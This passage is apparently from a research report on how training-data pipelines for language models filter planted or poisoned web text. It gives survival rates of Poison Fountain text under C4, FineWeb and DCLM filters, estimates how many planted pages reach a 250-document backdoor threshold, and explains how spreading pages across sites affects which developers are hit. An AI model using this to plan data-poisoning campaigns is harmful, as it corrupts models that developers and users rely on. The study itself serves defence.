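| Dolma 3 | Resiliparse | Rules from DCLM, site blocklists from FineWeb and RefinedWeb |
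| GneissWeb | Trafilatura, through FineWeb | FineWeb's documents |

*DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that the DCLM dataset uses the filtering rules of RefinedWeb, an older open dataset, because models trained on RefinedWeb had done best in its builders' comparison. The Olmo team followed DCLM's steps with small changes, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that these rules and a filter for English text reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, or 15.1%. IBM's *GneissWeb* (2025) starts with FineWeb instead of the raw crawl, so it can't contain a web page that FineWeb's filters removed.

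Some developers combine finished datasets. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu (a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages) and 40% DCLM worked well for a small model. A planted page can enter such a mixture through either dataset.

All this makes it more likely that one campaign will affect several models. If a blocklist omits a planted site, every developer who copies the list will let the site through unless a later filter catches it, though a list that includes the site protects them all.

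### Different pages from the same crawl

Despite these connections, the finished sets differ considerably. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) extracted text from the crawled pages behind DCLM with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied the same filters and duplicate removal to all three versions. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one.

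Some of this difference comes from duplicates, because two versions can keep different copies of the same text. But when Li and colleagues combined the three versions and removed duplicates again, the number of tokens fell by only 7–8%. Models trained on the separate versions scored about the same on standard language tests, so a developer has little reason to notice which pages its extraction software has lost. The choice of software could matter particularly for planted comments, because Trafilatura tries to preserve comments, while jusText looks for blocks of full sentences.

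Quality classifiers differ as well. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that two of them rated highly in the same crawl. Of the 1,000 websites that supplied the most pages under each classifier, only 368 were on both lists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, then trained its own, which agreed better with the team's judgements of quality. The team also uses the scores to weight each page in training, so two developers can keep the same planted page but give it different weights.

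Researchers can easily underestimate how much two datasets overlap. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that documents from C4, an older open dataset, made up only 0.04% of a related dataset called mC4-en. The figure could have been close to 10%, because mC4-en was about ten times the size of C4 and drew on all the crawls used for C4. The researchers suspected that formatting differences had prevented most matches. Comparisons by page, like the one Li and colleagues made, avoid this problem.

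The most relevant comparison is in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran actual planted text through their own reconstructions of three filtering pipelines. They collected 968 text documents from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI run to feed crawlers false but normal-looking text and program code. They also put a random sample of crawled pages through the same pipelines. The last row of the table divides 250 by the survival rate of the planted text.

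| | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that survived | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Random crawled pages that survived | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Planted pages needed for 250 to survive | about 490 | about 1,900 | about 250,000 |

Of 10,000 planted pages of this kind, a developer using C4's filters would keep about 5,000, one using FineWeb's would keep 1,300 and one using DCLM's would keep 10. The DCLM figure is very uncertain because the 0.1% rate behind it comes from a single document out of 968.

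DCLM's filters rejected nearly everything, including almost 99% of a sample from FineWeb, and did not detect that the planted text was false. None of the pipelines removed text for its errors, although people found errors in 110 of the 158 documents they checked. On C4 and FineWeb, the planted text survived filtering more often than the random pages, mainly because only 28.1% of the random pages were in English. If nearly all the surviving pages were English, about 54% of ordinary English pages survived on C4, slightly more than the planted text, and about 31% survived on FineWeb, more than twice the planted text's rate.

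Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found one planted page in the published FineWeb. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl had captured only 36 pages of the maze in the two crawls they searched. About 3% of such pages survived their version of FineWeb's filters, so they could expect about one in FineWeb (36 × 0.03 ≈ 1.1). The agreement is encouraging, but one page is very little evidence.

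### Rewriting, blocked crawlers and private sources

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed all the filters. A claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, but a trigger followed by random characters survived in only 1.2%. A campaign based on a trigger string could therefore fail with every developer that rewrites its data, while a false statement in normal prose would remain in most of the planted documents.

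Website owners add to the differences by blocking some crawlers and admitting others. Research cited by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a website security company, had chosen to block AI crawlers. These blocks mostly remove text that would compete with planted text, since people who plant text want crawlers to find it.

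A developer can make up for the loss by licensing text from publishers or by doing more of its own web crawling. Specialised crawls can add much text that the usual training sets lack. For example, 88% of the documents in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, had no match in the German training sets used for comparison. If those documents cover an obscure subject, a developer who uses them may have competing text where other developers have a data void.

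When planted text reaches an assistant through search, the search index matters instead of the training set, and it can make assistants differ just as much. Gemini was much more likely than ChatGPT to repeat planted claims from an established site, but much less likely to repeat those from new sites.

### What tokenizers reveal about closed developers

The companies behind the most widely used assistants don't publish their training sets or details of their crawlers, so outsiders can't count how often a planted page appears in the training data. But some publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which contains clues about the text they collected.

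Byte-pair encoding, the usual method for building a tokenizer's vocabulary, starts with single bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The order of the joins therefore depends on the sample.

For a simplified example, suppose the sample is a mixture of English and French. Pair A occurs 9 times per thousand characters in English and once in French, and pair B occurs 3 times in English and 6 times in French. If the tokenizer joined B first, B must have been more common in the mixture. Writing f for the French share,

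3(1 − f) + 6f > 9(1 − f) + f

which gives f > 6/11, so more than half the sample was French. Thousands of joins narrow the answer much further.

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase and colleagues, 2024) used the order of joins to estimate what developers put into these samples. About 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 47% for Mistral Nemo's. Llama 3's tokenizer extends GPT-3.5's, mainly to handle more languages (48%). Around 60% of the data for the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers was code. The method worked well on tokenizers whose data the researchers knew, but a developer may use a different mixture for the model itself.

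Large differences in language shares could change which subjects are data voids in each model. But language shares don't show whether two developers would keep the same English page, because two datasets that are both 39% non-English could have no pages in common.

A vocabulary can also contain traces of particular web pages. A phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the sample. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched tokens of more than two Chinese characters for phrases from Chinese pornography, gambling and other spam. Experts labelled the tokens in OpenAI's vocabularies, and a fine-tuned model labelled the rest.

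| Vocabulary | Spam or anomalous tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |

Every developer's crawler could have found the spam on the public web, but it left far more traces in one vocabulary than in the others. The share for Llama 3 looks high only because its vocabulary has about 100 long Chinese tokens. OpenAI's older vocabulary contained none of the spam, so one developer's data can differ as much between generations as it does from a competitor's.

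This evidence is limited because a developer can build the tokenizer from one sample of text and then clean the data before training the model. When asked to repeat the spam tokens, GPT-4o got only 54.2% right, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in the later training. It's also possible that OpenAI removed much of it before pretraining. In that case, the spam tokens would show that the company collected the spam, but not that the model learned much from it.

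### Four developers and one campaign

A calculation can show when differences between developers would matter. Suppose that four developers collect the same planted pages, that each independently keeps any given page with a probability of 5.5%, and that a model changes its behaviour once its training set contains 250 of those pages. That threshold comes from the trigger-string experiments and may be quite different for other kinds of planted text.

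With N planted pages, each developer keeps 0.055 × N on average, and chance makes the number vary by about √(N × 0.055 × 0.945) either way. The developers "split" if at least one keeps 250 or more pages and at least one keeps fewer.

| Planted pages | Average number kept | Chance that a given developer reaches 250 | Chance that the four split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
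| 4,000 | 220 | 2% | 8% |
| 4,550 | 250 | about 50% | 87% |
| 5,200 | 286 | 99% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 550 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

A campaign of about 4,500 planted pages has an even chance of working on each developer's model, so it could succeed with some developers and fail with others. Such a split is likely only in a narrow range around that number. A campaign of 1,000 pages fails with every developer, and one of 10,000 succeeds with every developer, even though any two would share only about 30 (10,000 × 0.055²) of the 550 planted pages that each keeps. Low overlap between training sets is therefore poor protection against a large campaign, because each developer can take in different planted pages that all make the same claim.

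The result changes if filters accept or reject whole sites. Suppose the planted pages are on m sites with at least 250 pages each, and each developer accepts a site with a probability of 5.5%. A developer now escapes only by rejecting every site, which has a probability of 0.945^m. The chance of a split is

1 − (1 − 0.945^m)⁴ − (0.945^m)⁴

If all the pages are on one site, the chance of a split between developers is 20%, whether the site has 10,000 pages or 10 million. In nearly all the other cases, every developer rejects the site. If the attacker spreads the 10,000 pages over 20 sites of 500 pages each, the chance of a split is 78%, and putting ten times as many pages on the same sites doesn't change it. The developers agree again only if the attacker adds more sites. With 100 sites, the chance of a split falls to about 1%.

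Real filters fall somewhere between these two versions. Ostendorff scored about 3 million crawled documents from more than 530,000 sites with ten classifiers, and measured how much of the variation in scores was between sites:

share between sites = variance between sites/(variance between sites + variance within sites)

A value of 1 would mean that all pages on a site get the same score, and 0 that knowing the site doesn't help predict a page's score. The ten classifiers gave values from 0.43 to 0.62, so about half of the variation in scores was between sites. The whole-site version therefore suits a network that publishes on its own sites better than comments scattered across thousands of other people's sites.

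Neither version accounts for the connections between developers. If all four copied the same blocklist and used no other filter, they would all accept a site or all reject it. The calculation also gives every developer the same average rate, which is probably its least realistic assumption. It took about 490 Poison Fountain pages to reach the threshold with C4's filters and 250,000 with DCLM's. If developers differ that much, campaigns across a very wide range of sizes would affect some models and not others.

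### A scanning error in models from two developers

The accidental phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" provides rare evidence of what commercial models from different developers took in. It sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.

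The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the nonsense version. People who look for fraudulent research had come to treat it as a sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fake studies. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that the publisher Elsevier at first said it was "content" with the wording in one paper, whose senior author was one of its editors. Elsevier later issued a correction.

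Snoswell and colleagues, at Queensland University of Technology, gave language models passages from the original papers and checked how the models continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase. GPT-3.5 assigned it 2.2 times the probability of the next most likely continuation. The error also appeared in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, but not in two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT.

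The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source of the error. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, that the change between GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed roughly when the error had entered the models.

The phrase was a data void until the scanning error filled it. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so its training data probably contained the phrase only in the scans, the few papers published by then and copies of them. That would be far fewer than 250 different documents, although the crawls may have contained many copies. Continuing a passage from one of those papers is also easier than learning a new behaviour. The test doesn't show that the models would recommend the technique to someone asking about microscopes.

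Common Crawl is a plausible source, but the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-2 and BERT trained on different data from GPT-3, but they were also much smaller, so they may have been worse at memorizing rare phrases. OpenAI and Anthropic could have got the scans from an archive of scientific papers, or from two different places. A shared source of some kind seems likely, because two models would hardly produce the same scanning error independently. Models can produce the same made-up package name without a shared source, by following common naming habits, though most of those names came from only one model.

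The test included newer models from only two developers, and Snoswell and colleagues did not report how many passages they used or how often each model made the mistake. The test shows that one error on an obscure subject can reach models from more than one company, but not how often that happens. Researchers noticed this phrase because it had spread into published papers, and they would be unlikely to notice a phrase that one developer had taken in and the others had filtered out.

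The contrast with the Chinese spam may be partly due to where the text appeared. Few developers would want to exclude sites that host scanned articles from a scientific journal, while blocklists usually target gambling and pornography sites. But this can't be the whole explanation, because spammers also insert their text into respectable sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a Chinese news page in mC4 with normal main text but spam at the top and bottom, including one gambling phrase that appeared 67 times.
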